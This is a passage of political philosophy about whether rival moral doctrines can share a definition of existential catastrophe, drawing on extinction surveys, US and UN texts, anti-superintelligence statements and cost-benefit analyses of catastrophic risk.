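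Two outcomes seem fairly sure to meet that stricter standard: an event that kills everyone, or a large share of humanity, and a regime that rules the whole world permanently, kills or imprisons its opponents and leaves most people in misery. Each condition in the second description persuades someone who might otherwise hesitate to call the outcome ruin. Utilitarians and suffering-focused critics would object to the misery, and contractualists to the treatment of opponents. But each added condition also excludes some regimes, so a tyranny whose subjects are happy is not on the list, although followers of Rawls would have good reason to want it there.

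Greaves offers a possible way to extend the list. She accepts that people who do not think extinction very bad would need a different benchmark for catastrophe, but she leaves that benchmark open. Cruel and permanent tyranny is a natural candidate, since all six doctrines at least lean towards condemning it, and ruin would then be anything about as bad as that tyranny. But the transhumanist might judge the villages nearly as bad, and the Thomist would strongly disagree. Comparing outcomes in this way requires a full set of values, not just the few needed to recognise an entry on a list.

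So even agreement on the worst outcomes depends on moral claims. Anyone who accepts the two entries has to believe that killing people is terrible, that misery matters, and that people should not live for ever under rulers they cannot remove. A nihilist or a committed tyrant would deny these claims. But accepting the entries does not require a view on how many people there should be, whether human nature ought to change or what history is for, which are the questions on which the columns reverse.

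A total utilitarian could still object that the list is not neutral, because it matches the contractualist column almost exactly. Contractualists condemn the massacre and the tyranny but have no complaint about peaceful childlessness, the villages (if they have some medicine) or a replacement that nobody resists. They therefore give up almost nothing by accepting the list, while utilitarians and transhumanists give up most of what they care about.

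The list resembles the contractualist view, but the two differ on the cases the list omits. Contractualists think a peaceful end to humanity would wrong nobody, whereas leaving it off the list implies no judgment either way. The compromise would fail if officials treated the omission as a judgment, for example by dismissing a proposal to support families or restrict artificial successors because no existential risk was involved.

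## Evidence of agreement in surveys, laws and public statements

Most people have never worked out what their religion or philosophy implies about the end of humanity, so what a philosopher infers from a doctrine may differ from what its followers believe. Surveys, laws and public statements give some evidence of those followers' beliefs.

This evidence can't establish an overlapping consensus by itself, because Rawls asked which doctrines could support a conception, whereas a poll only measures how many people agree. If 80 per cent of a country think extinction would be terrible, the other 20 per cent may have answered carelessly, or they may include every member of some reasonable religion. The 80 per cent may also hold their view for reasons that would lead them to disagree in the next case. Cremer and Kemp point out that a moral view can be unrepresentative and still correct. They still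 want more surveys, and think experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's intuitions.

Evidence can still count against a consensus, because a definition that many thoughtful people reject does not have general support. It can also distinguish a consensus from a truce by showing why people agree and what they do when the balance of power changes.

### Four-fifths of humanity or all of it

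Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone destroys the whole future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The 80 per cent figure makes recovery more believable than Parfit's 99 per cent. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst then chose which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying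 or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Some participants read one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, people became sterile instead of dying. In the third, participants were also reminded that humanity could have a long future after losing 80 per cent of its members, but none after losing everyone. In the fourth, utopian version, the survivors' descendants would have a future better than today "in every conceivable way". Schubert and colleagues also gave the plain and utopian versions to 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause.

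| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

With the plain wording, 83 per cent of the British participants and 88 per cent of the Americans ranked the outcomes in the expected order, but only 66 per cent of the Oxford students did. So most people agree that the death of everyone is the worst of the three outcomes, though far fewer think that losing the future is worse than losing the first 80 per cent of humanity.

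The rest may still see a further loss in extinction. Someone could agree with Frick that humanity is valuable for its own sake and still think that about six billion deaths matter more. The question measures how large people think the further loss is, and a low answer is compatible with several doctrines.

The sterility version comes closest to the childless decline that divides Sidgwick from Narveson. In Britain, 83 per cent put universal sterility last, even though it causes no early deaths in the story. But the childlessness is involuntary, so participants may have objected to its effect on people who want children. The American result is also weaker, since the rise from 19 to 29 per cent fell just short of statistical significance.

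The utopian version has the largest effect because it adds a premise about how good the future will be. People can accept that premise without becoming total utilitarians. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale (midpoint 4), so respondents only weakly supported the central premise of total utilitarianism. Yet 78 per cent of the same people called human extinction bad.

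*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Future of Life Institute commentary on the research, suggests that laypeople may have "relatively unstable" views on how bad extinction would be, partly because most have thought little about the subject. This limits what the percentages can show about a Rawlsian consensus, which depends on what people would endorse after reflection. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The existential-risk supporters have presumably reflected longest, but many may have joined the cause because they already held this view.

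Still, a definition that makes the lost future the main part of the disaster matches the unprompted views of only about a fifth of the American and British participants. The others could accept a definition based on mass death much more easily.

### A priority, but seldom the first

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In 2022, 69 per cent of 185 Americans answered "bad", as did 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and 66 per cent of 251 Americans in 2024. Fewer than one in ten in each group answered "good", but between 21 and 27 per cent answered "neither".

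That last group is too large for a political liberal to ignore. Participants were about evenly divided on whether extinction would be sudden or gradual, so some of the group may have imagined a slow and gentle end, but most participants assumed a catastrophe with great suffering. The survey doesn't show whether the people who answered "neither" would refuse to condemn a massacre or had something else in mind.

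Participants also rated possible reasons for thinking extinction bad. They gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, failing in our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The concern about lost progress resembles Ord's appeal to our inheritance, and Finneron-Burns could accept the concern about pain. This is some evidence that people reach the same judgement for different moral reasons, although participants were rating a list the researchers had written.

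The agreement weakens when extinction is ranked against other problems. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction risk alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

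The median American put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it should be the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these judgements by asking some participants to consider the death of a city of a million people before the death of everyone. This cut the median probability of extinction that people required to make preventing it a top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it didn't make them more likely to favour extinction prevention over other issues. In another experiment, a short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12 to 5 per cent, but it didn't change their priorities either.

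The untrained groups in the two experiments used the same scale, from −3 for current social issues to +3 for preventing extinction. One group averaged 0.54 and the other −0.68, so it is unclear which priority the public favors. Building a shared concept on expected value would be risky, because people's priorities respond so little to the quantities used to calculate it.

Messages about artificial intelligence show a similar pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most mobilising themes. A message can fail because people find it unpleasant or far-fetched, so this doesn't show that they would accept extinction. It does suggest that people who support the same AI policy will often be thinking about something other than extinction.

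These surveys are little help in comparing followers of different doctrines, the comparison that matters most to a Rawlsian. Chinese and American participants gave broadly similar answers, but two online samples of fewer than 200 people can't represent two civilisations. Schubert's and Coleman's main results don't compare Catholics with Buddhists, or believers who expect a last judgement with people who don't.

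### Laws for people not yet born

For their chapter *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 2,938 laypeople in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants widely supported giving future people more legal protection than they have now. They also favoured giving some future people legal personhood and standing, which would let someone bring a case in their name. In some lawmaking scenarios, participants put the interests of future people above those of living people.

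Martínez and Winter (2023), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, report that support for the principles behind such protection doesn't depend on gender, culture or politics, and that legal experts share it. In an article for the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, they add that people see a larger gap between actual and desired protection for the far future than for animals, the environment or foreigners.

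Other research makes this support look less firm. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) cites several studies in which people gave less moral weight to future generations, especially distant ones, and put present needs first. People can, without contradiction, want the law to do more for their descendants while caring more about themselves. But endorsing a right in a survey doesn't require them to give anything up for it.

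All ten countries in the larger survey are democracies, so the results are better evidence of consensus within democracies, Rawls's original setting, than of a worldwide consensus. The results also concern how we should treat future people if there are any. Benatar could hope that there will be no later generations and still support a strict law against leaving them nuclear waste.

### Definitions that legislators accepted

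In 2022 the United States Congress defined existential risk in a statute as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). The definition keeps the word "potential" from Bostrom and Ord, but here it means only that something might happen. Neither a permanent dictatorship nor a world without advanced technology is an existential risk under this law.

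The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act also defines global catastrophic risk, which covers events that could "significantly harm or set back" human civilisation at the global scale. The Senate bill would have added "or destroy", according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

Only the Act's phrase "set back" could revive the old dispute, because it assumes that civilisation has a direction. A transhumanist might see a devout, low-technology world as a setback, while a believer might see it as progress. But the Act refers to events or incidents, so it wouldn't naturally cover a change that people adopted peacefully over several centuries.

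The Act's definition is narrower than the one some of its natural supporters use. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), a study of lawyers who work on behalf of future generations, uses a definition that includes "irreversible trajectories of human suffering" as well as extinction. A cruel and permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe under that definition, but could at most be a global catastrophe under the Act.

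Senators from both parties sponsored the bill, which suggests broader agreement than a party-line vote would. But Congress passed it as part of that year's defence bill, so few members can have based their vote on this definition. The Act also demands very little. Under the U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must assess the risk. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026) lists the threats they must consider, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and new technologies. A legislator who cares about trillions of future people and one who cares only about the next election could both support such a study.

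So the Act is weak evidence of moral agreement but good evidence that opponents can adopt a clear definition. They could agree on this one because Congress left humanity's purpose out of it, and because people can tell whether an outcome meets the definition without sharing a legislator's reasons for supporting it.

In September 2024, governments at the United Nations warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" without defining either kind. The warning is in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted without a vote after Russia tried and failed to add a clause against interference in states' domestic affairs. They also adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, which commits them to protect the needs and interests of people who don't yet exist. The Declaration assumes that these people will inherit the planet and doesn't define ruin as the loss of humanity's potential.

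When a term is undefined, each government can supply its own meaning. Leaders of low-lying island states often call climate change an existential threat, meaning that their countries may disappear under the sea. A nuclear power may use the same adjective for an enemy that threatens its own survival. Neither means human extinction. The Pact is therefore clearer evidence that governments use the same words than that they share a judgement.

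### One ban, many reasons

Public statements make it easier to compare people's reasons, because signatories often explain why they signed. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These companies compete with one another, and many of the other signatories criticize them, but they all accepted a sentence that mentioned extinction and left out humanity's potential.

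The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. The statement's preamble lists concerns about economic obsolescence, freedom, dignity, loss of control, national security and extinction, without ranking them.

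The first signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that the organisers recruited conservatives partly to appeal to Trump's movement. The organisers' political motive doesn't show that the signatories lacked moral reasons for joining.

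Hardin (2026) collects some of those reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell points to the chance of extinction and says the statement is only a request for adequate safety measures. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, speaks of human rights and "our common humanity". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to companies that groom children and make "zillions of dollars" from advertising.

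Bannon gave his reasons in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). He believes that the Holy Spirit makes us in the image of God and that people who build such machines are trying to do God's work themselves. The interviewer says he sees AI as part of a blasphemous transhumanist project. This view partly resembles Riedener's Thomist argument from pride, though Bannon speaks of summoning a demon and uses much less scholastic language.

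People with opposed doctrines support one policy here, and many of their reasons are moral, so their agreement resembles what Rawls hoped for. But they would probably disagree about what success looks like. If researchers proved that they could build a safe superintelligence and the public approved, Russell's stated objection would disappear. Bannon's would presumably remain, because making the machine safe would not make it less blasphemous. A transhumanist could have signed in the hope of reaching a posthuman future safely, but Bannon would see that future as the disaster to be prevented.

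*New statement calls for not building superintelligence* recounts a related complaint about vagueness from the policy analyst Dean Ball. He argued that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign, since it might require a global body with dangerous powers. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a concern and design the policy later. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, whose supporters hadn't yet defined "child" or "labour".

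Tegmark's comparison with child labour supports a joint campaign better than it supports a shared concept. Opponents of child labour could disagree about whether a fifteen-year-old was a child and still agree that a six-year-old in a coal mine was a clear case. Russell and Bannon also agree on a clear case, a machine that kills everyone, but they don't agree that a safe machine that merely replaces us would be another.

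Another reason they might share concerns who decides. Bannon asked whether "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the future can't be left to a few "Big Tech oligarchs". Sanders wants people throughout the world to determine it, while Bannon speaks of the American people, so they would disagree about whose votes count. But neither needs a theology or a theory of population to object when a few companies make an irreversible decision for everyone, so this reason comes closer to public reason than any other in these statements.

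### Allies and their next disagreement

In January 2026 some 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans to look for wider common ground on AI. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes church leaders and conservative academics meeting with trade unionists and progressive organisers. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and at least 94 per cent of those present approved every item in it.

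The organisers had chosen whom to invite and deliberately left out the AI industry, so the figure doesn't measure agreement across society. They then commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Eighty per cent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The participants were about evenly divided between the parties, which makes the result stronger evidence of agreement. But a choice between two such descriptions shows little about what voters would give up for oversight, or what they think human control is for.

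One clause in the declaration resembles Ord's idea of potential. It opposes AI development that would "severely limit humanity's future options". Yet the preamble condemns an influential fringe that "advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Together, the passages defend humanity's future options but exclude the future transhumanists want. Most signatories may see no conflict, because they don't regard a posthuman future as an option for *humanity*. A transhumanist would object that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a posthuman future could be humanity's own.

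The coalition's members also give different accounts of what they are protecting. In a supplementary statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, calls work an essential element of human dignity. A contemplative monk could sign the declaration without believing that. In Rawls's terms, this disagreement is harmless because the institute keeps its additional reason out of the shared declaration.

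Randi Weingarten, the head of a large teachers' union, gave Nguyen a more strategic account. She said her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, but they would be nervous if it joined forces with religious groups and political opponents. Another participant argued that nobody would have the luxury of debating other issues "if we don't get this thing right". People who expect to resume their quarrel after the danger passes may be in a truce, even if they all think the danger is morally terrible.

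Rachel Bovard, a conservative who shares Bannon's hostility to transhumanism, told conservatives in a speech quoted by Blaze Media that "coalitions are only means, not ends". She was warning them about alliances with Silicon Valley, but a partner on the left could reasonably wonder whether the advice also applied to alliances with the left.

A smaller alliance has already ended. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a March 2026 meeting in New York of the group Humans First, which brought together Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become prominent in the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later the group announced that it would become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" campaigning for an "America First AI policy".

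Ornstein and Allen could keep opposing the same machines from separate organisations, so the change doesn't prove that either side's concern was insincere. A conservative government would pass Rawls's test for a real consensus if it banned superintelligence and kept protecting its opponents' say over the future, but none of these groups has yet had that much power.

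## Whether a shared concept can set priorities

The conservatives and socialists who oppose superintelligence agree that it is dangerous, but they have not agreed on how much to give up to avoid the danger. Similarly, most of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed called extinction bad but ranked several everyday problems above it. A shared concept of existential risk will have little political effect unless it helps people settle such trade-offs.

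Suppose citizens have accepted the short list of catastrophes that rival doctrines can probably share: an event that kills everyone or a large part of humanity, and a cruel world tyranny that nobody can remove.

### Reasonable disagreement within politics

Rawls hoped that people who disagree about religion and philosophy could still agree about the basis of politics. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, Gaus argues that the free use of reason leads them to disagree about politics too.

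Rawls held that a government uses its power properly only under a constitution whose essentials we can reasonably expect every free and equal citizen to endorse. A constitution founded on Catholicism fails this test because we cannot reasonably expect an atheist to endorse it. Gaus points out that a constitution founded on a much narrower belief can fail for the same reason. Many people believe that hard workers deserve more than others without holding any wider system, but we cannot reasonably expect someone who reasonably rejects this belief to endorse a constitution that depends on it. So the test excludes every belief that people reasonably dispute, whether or not it belongs to a comprehensive doctrine.

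Reasonable people can disagree about most political beliefs, because the burdens of judgment also affect citizens who weigh liberty against equality or security. Rawls accepted that there are many versions of liberalism and that people may have to vote even on constitutional essentials. Gaus imagines a citizen, Alpha, who reasonably believes that a just constitution protects private property. The majority prefers Rawls's own theory, which permits socialism, and sets up a market socialist economy. Nobody can reasonably expect Alpha to endorse that constitution, so by Rawls's principle it is illegitimate. Gaus concludes that free reasoning leads everyone to agree only on the abstract idea of a liberal order, with certain basic rights, a special priority for those rights, and enough resources for everyone to use them.

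Rawls sometimes seems to require only that citizens see a constitution as reasonable, even if they would prefer another. Gaus replies that this weaker test would allow a constitution based on Mill's ideal of individuality, which Rawls wanted to rule out.

The same problem arises when people share a definition of ruin. Suppose a treaty would close a branch of virus research and let inspectors read the messages of everyone who works in a biology laboratory. By agreed estimates, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing two billion people would fall by 1 in 10,000. The treaty would also delay new treatments, so 2,000 more patients would die each year.

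Clara supports the treaty because it prevents 200,000 expected deaths a year and causes 2,000. David opposes it because each person alive gains only a 1-in-40,000 reduction in their yearly risk of death, while patients who are already ill lose their lives. He also thinks a free society should not read the letters of people it suspects of nothing. Clara and David accept the same definition and the same numbers, and neither appeals to scripture or to trillions of future people.

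Under the shared concept, they agree that the pandemic would be a catastrophe, and Clara has to produce evidence that it could kill on that scale. But the concept cannot set priorities by itself, because it doesn't determine how to weigh a small benefit to everyone against a large loss to a few. Somebody has to decide that, presumably by a vote, and the losing side will live under a law it reasonably rejects. That outcome is a smaller problem for a definition of ruin than for a constitution, because people can share a definition without using it to justify every law.

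### Putting a price on small risks

Governments already decide how much to spend on safety without asking citizens what makes life worth living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the usual method, cost-benefit analysis, to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing them even if future generations do not matter.

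They count only events that kill at least five billion people, and rely mainly on Ord's 2020 estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. Since such an event would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

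Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that checks waterways and sewage for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. The costs they list total about 320 billion dollars over a decade, and they allow for 400 billion. They assume the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

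To put a value on this, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay for slightly lower risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay 700 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay seven million dollars to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was 11.8 million dollars, with a range from about 7 million to 16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley start with the lowest figure. The central calculation then has three steps:

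0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 183,000 lives

183,000 × 7 million dollars ≈ 1.28 trillion dollars

1.28 trillion dollars ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ 650 billion dollars

In the last step, Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year, cautiously assuming that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives after ten years. They round down during the calculation and get 646 billion dollars, still well above the cost.

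The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last two rows go beyond the original calculations. In both, the programme removes about 5 per cent of the total risk, the same share as in the first row.

| Assumptions | Benefit (billion dollars) | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious case | 646 | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | 517 | 1.3 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | 3,230 | 8 |
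| Risk falls by 0.5 points, a life is worth 11.8 million dollars, 3 per cent discount rate | 8,050 | 20 |
| Cautious case, with no risk from AI | 284 | 0.7 |
| Cautious case, with a tenth of the total risk | 65 | 0.2 |

So the cautious case fails if Ord greatly overestimated the risks, or if he was wrong only about AI. Shulman and Thornley think the fourth row is closer to the truth, and on its assumptions the programme would be worth twice its cost even if the total risk were a tenth as large. But that row assumes the programme cuts the decade's risk by 0.5 points, which is more than a quarter of it, and they offer this figure as their own judgment.

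Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer. COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars by one estimate, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, which is more than these measures cost.

People choosing a career sometimes argue more simply that if AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in their lifetime, or engineered disease at least a 0.1 per cent chance, that is reason enough to work on prevention, whatever they believe about the far future. With eight billion people alive, those chances amount to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. Like Leech's argument from a common cause, this one depends on whether anyone's efforts would lower the risk. Someone who works on poverty or factory farming could accept both figures and continue that work.

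Neither argument needs a concept of existential risk. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the last death counts no more than the first, and preventing a death in a nuclear winter has the same value as preventing one on the road, though they suggest it should perhaps have a higher value. The concept may still help direct officials' attention, since they are unlikely to calculate the benefit of preventing something they have never considered. The American law of 2022 uses the concept this way.

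### What longtermists would add

Shulman and Thornley contrast their policy with a strongly longtermist one, which treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. A government with that policy might pay scientists to leave slightly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies and permanently cut their residents off from the world. It might reduce pensions, medical care and arts funding to pay for these measures. Shulman and Thornley expect that such a government would lose most citizens' support.

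A policy based on cost-benefit analysis would spend less. It would also give relatively more weight to nuclear war, which could easily kill billions of people but, by Ord's estimate, has only a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining humanity's future this century. It would provide little reason to build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation, because refuges would save hardly anyone alive today.

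Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist one. The most effective measures pass the cost-benefit test anyway, and each measure tends to make the next less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it ruins humanity's future. The total risk is then 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the total by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network has already halved the second chance, the same research cuts it by only a quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion depends on how fast returns diminish, which this example doesn't establish.

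They would also fund refuges with whatever citizens are willing to spend on their moral commitments. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. American rules on wheelchair access offer a precedent. The Department of Justice noted that their benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs valued the change at only pennies each.

This arrangement lets a Thomist, a Confucian and a total utilitarian contribute for different reasons, without persuading one another. It is also stable in a way Rawls wanted, because if longtermists won over most of the public, spending on refuges would rise but the rule for setting it would stay the same. Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to follow this rule in private lobbying as well as in public. They argue that longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that people will keep longtermists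 out of politics if they fear them. If longtermists became powerful enough not to need anyone's trust, only the first reason would still apply.

### How neutral is cost-benefit analysis?

Officials who use cost-benefit analysis do not have to ask why people want to live. They can give a monk's life and a gambler's life the same value, which makes the method attractive to a political liberal.

But using the method means taking a side about justice, because it adds up small benefits to many people and compares the total with large losses to a few, which is what David objects to. If officials applied it to the treaty and counted only lives, they would decide in Clara's favour. Rawls similarly criticised utilitarianism for neglecting the distinction between persons.

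How much people will pay also depends on how much money they have. American agencies reduce this problem by valuing everybody's life at the same figure, but a poor country that based its figure on what its own citizens would pay would find far fewer precautions worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation leaves out the 96 per cent of humanity who are not American, although they note that including other people would strengthen their case.

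Discounting matters most for the far future. At 7 per cent a year, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing about 870 deaths a century from now, or about 19 at 3 per cent. Agencies defend the practice on the grounds that the money could earn returns elsewhere and that people prefer to have benefits sooner. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) observe in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that most philosophers deny that we should discount well-being itself. Rawls's parties could not accept a preference for the present either.

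The value of a statistical life also doesn't put a price on tyranny. Officials could ask people what they would pay to avoid a permanent dictatorship, but many would think it wrong to treat their freedom as something to buy.

These objections matter less for the programme that Shulman and Thornley propose. David has no obvious reason to oppose vaccines, masks or sewage tests, which cost money but do not require the state to sacrifice anyone. Citizens with different views of justice can support cheap precautions without agreeing on a method. They need a shared method when a precaution would take away somebody's liberty or life, and cost-benefit analysis is most controversial in those cases.

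### Protecting the living and declaring an emergency

A government may have no right to impose a precaution, even one whose benefits exceed its costs. Depending on the theory, a government is legitimate if the governed consent to it, if it can justify its laws to every reasonable citizen, or if it follows fair democratic procedures. Barrett and Schmidt see a stark conflict between these theories and many longtermist policies, because citizens have generally not consented to, agreed with or voted for such policies.

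They tentatively suggest that governments may be able to justify measures against existential risk to all reasonable citizens because the same disasters threaten people already alive, which would partly solve the problem. This seems right about the aim, since nearly every reasonable doctrine accepts protection from violent death as a reason for the state to act. David wants protection from pandemics as much as Clara does, but this shared aim doesn't justify every means of pursuing it.

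The political theorist Ross Mittiga makes the bolder argument that when a danger is grave enough, a government may legitimately use powers that would be illegitimate in normal times, as many governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. He adds that climate change may be a continuing emergency of this kind. Longtermists could say the same of existential risk. Barrett and Schmidt reply that most theorists think a government can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. They also warn that a perpetual state of emergency could lead to abuses of power and permanent totalitarian control.

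People tolerate emergency powers largely because they expect emergencies to end. Ord's estimates describe dangers that will last for at least a century, and it is hard to say when anyone could declare them over. If the shared concept counts tyranny as a catastrophe too, citizens can use it to argue against emergency powers, because a government that suspended elections for a century to prevent a pandemic would come close to tyranny.

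Longtermists might answer that governments must also justify themselves to future people. Barrett and Schmidt report that Tyler John and Ludvig Beckman disagree about this. John argues that whatever makes a government answerable to its citizens, such as its power to coerce them, also makes it answerable to later generations. Beckman replies that we cannot rule over future people, because they can repeal our laws. His reply works for taxes and building regulations, but nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Future people who will live with our decisions therefore seem to have some claim on us, though this doesn't settle whose liberty a government may restrict for their sake.

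### Should justice require democracy?

Porter and Gibbons conclude from their original-position argument that existential risk gives the parties a significant reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. Most voters know little about politics, because learning takes effort and a single vote hardly ever changes the result. For similar reasons, they have little incentive to correct their biases. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that voters will notice soon to protection against disasters that may be centuries away.

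Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to Forrest, who has to bet on several kinds of horse race before he can study the field. He sees that one colt is badly injured. The other horses might be in worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. The parties can't study every possible political system either, so Porter and Gibbons would let societies experiment, for example by giving well-informed citizens more political power or choosing legislators by lot. A society could depart from equal political liberty, but it would still have to meet Rawls's other requirements, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and any political inequality would have to benefit the people with less power.

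They don't claim to know which system would minimise existential risk, or even that democracy wouldn't. They also acknowledge that their reason may not be decisive, because they don't assess the other arguments for democracy, above all Rawls's argument that equal political rights support citizens' self-respect.

Porter and Gibbons deny that unequal political power is necessarily an insult. Judges who can strike down laws have a power that other citizens lack, and Rawls thought this could be just. They also doubt that reforming democracy would be enough. An ombudsman for future generations might make a government look further ahead, but voters could still be ignorant and irrational about the distant future. Porter and Gibbons accept that existing democracies do better than existing autocracies, but suspect that this may be due to liberal institutions rather than voting. Some untried system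 that is liberal but not democratic might do better still.

Experiments seem unlikely to settle this. Researchers cannot compare how many existential catastrophes each system has allowed, because even one would be unacceptable. As Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, researchers would have to judge each system by how well it made informed, long-term decisions in general. If an experiment went badly, people without a vote might have no peaceful way to end it.

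In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions even for a future with vastly more capable AI and settlements in space. One of their arguments is about how leaders stay in power. Suppose a leader has a billion dollars to spend. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each of them a million. A president who needs five million votes could give each supporter only 200 dollars, so she will do better to pay for things everyone can share, such as roads and research.

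Everyone also benefits from protection against pandemics and nuclear war. But the president gains votes for it only if people notice it, and they rarely notice when a pandemic has been prevented. The argument therefore supports democracy as a source of public goods in general more than it answers Porter and Gibbons's worry about short-term thinking.

Goldstein and Salib have a better answer to the worry about ignorant voters. Voters only need to see that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, which they can do without knowing which policy is best. This helps against would-be tyrants and dangers that give some warning, such as a series of laboratory leaks, but not against dangers where the first mistake kills everyone.

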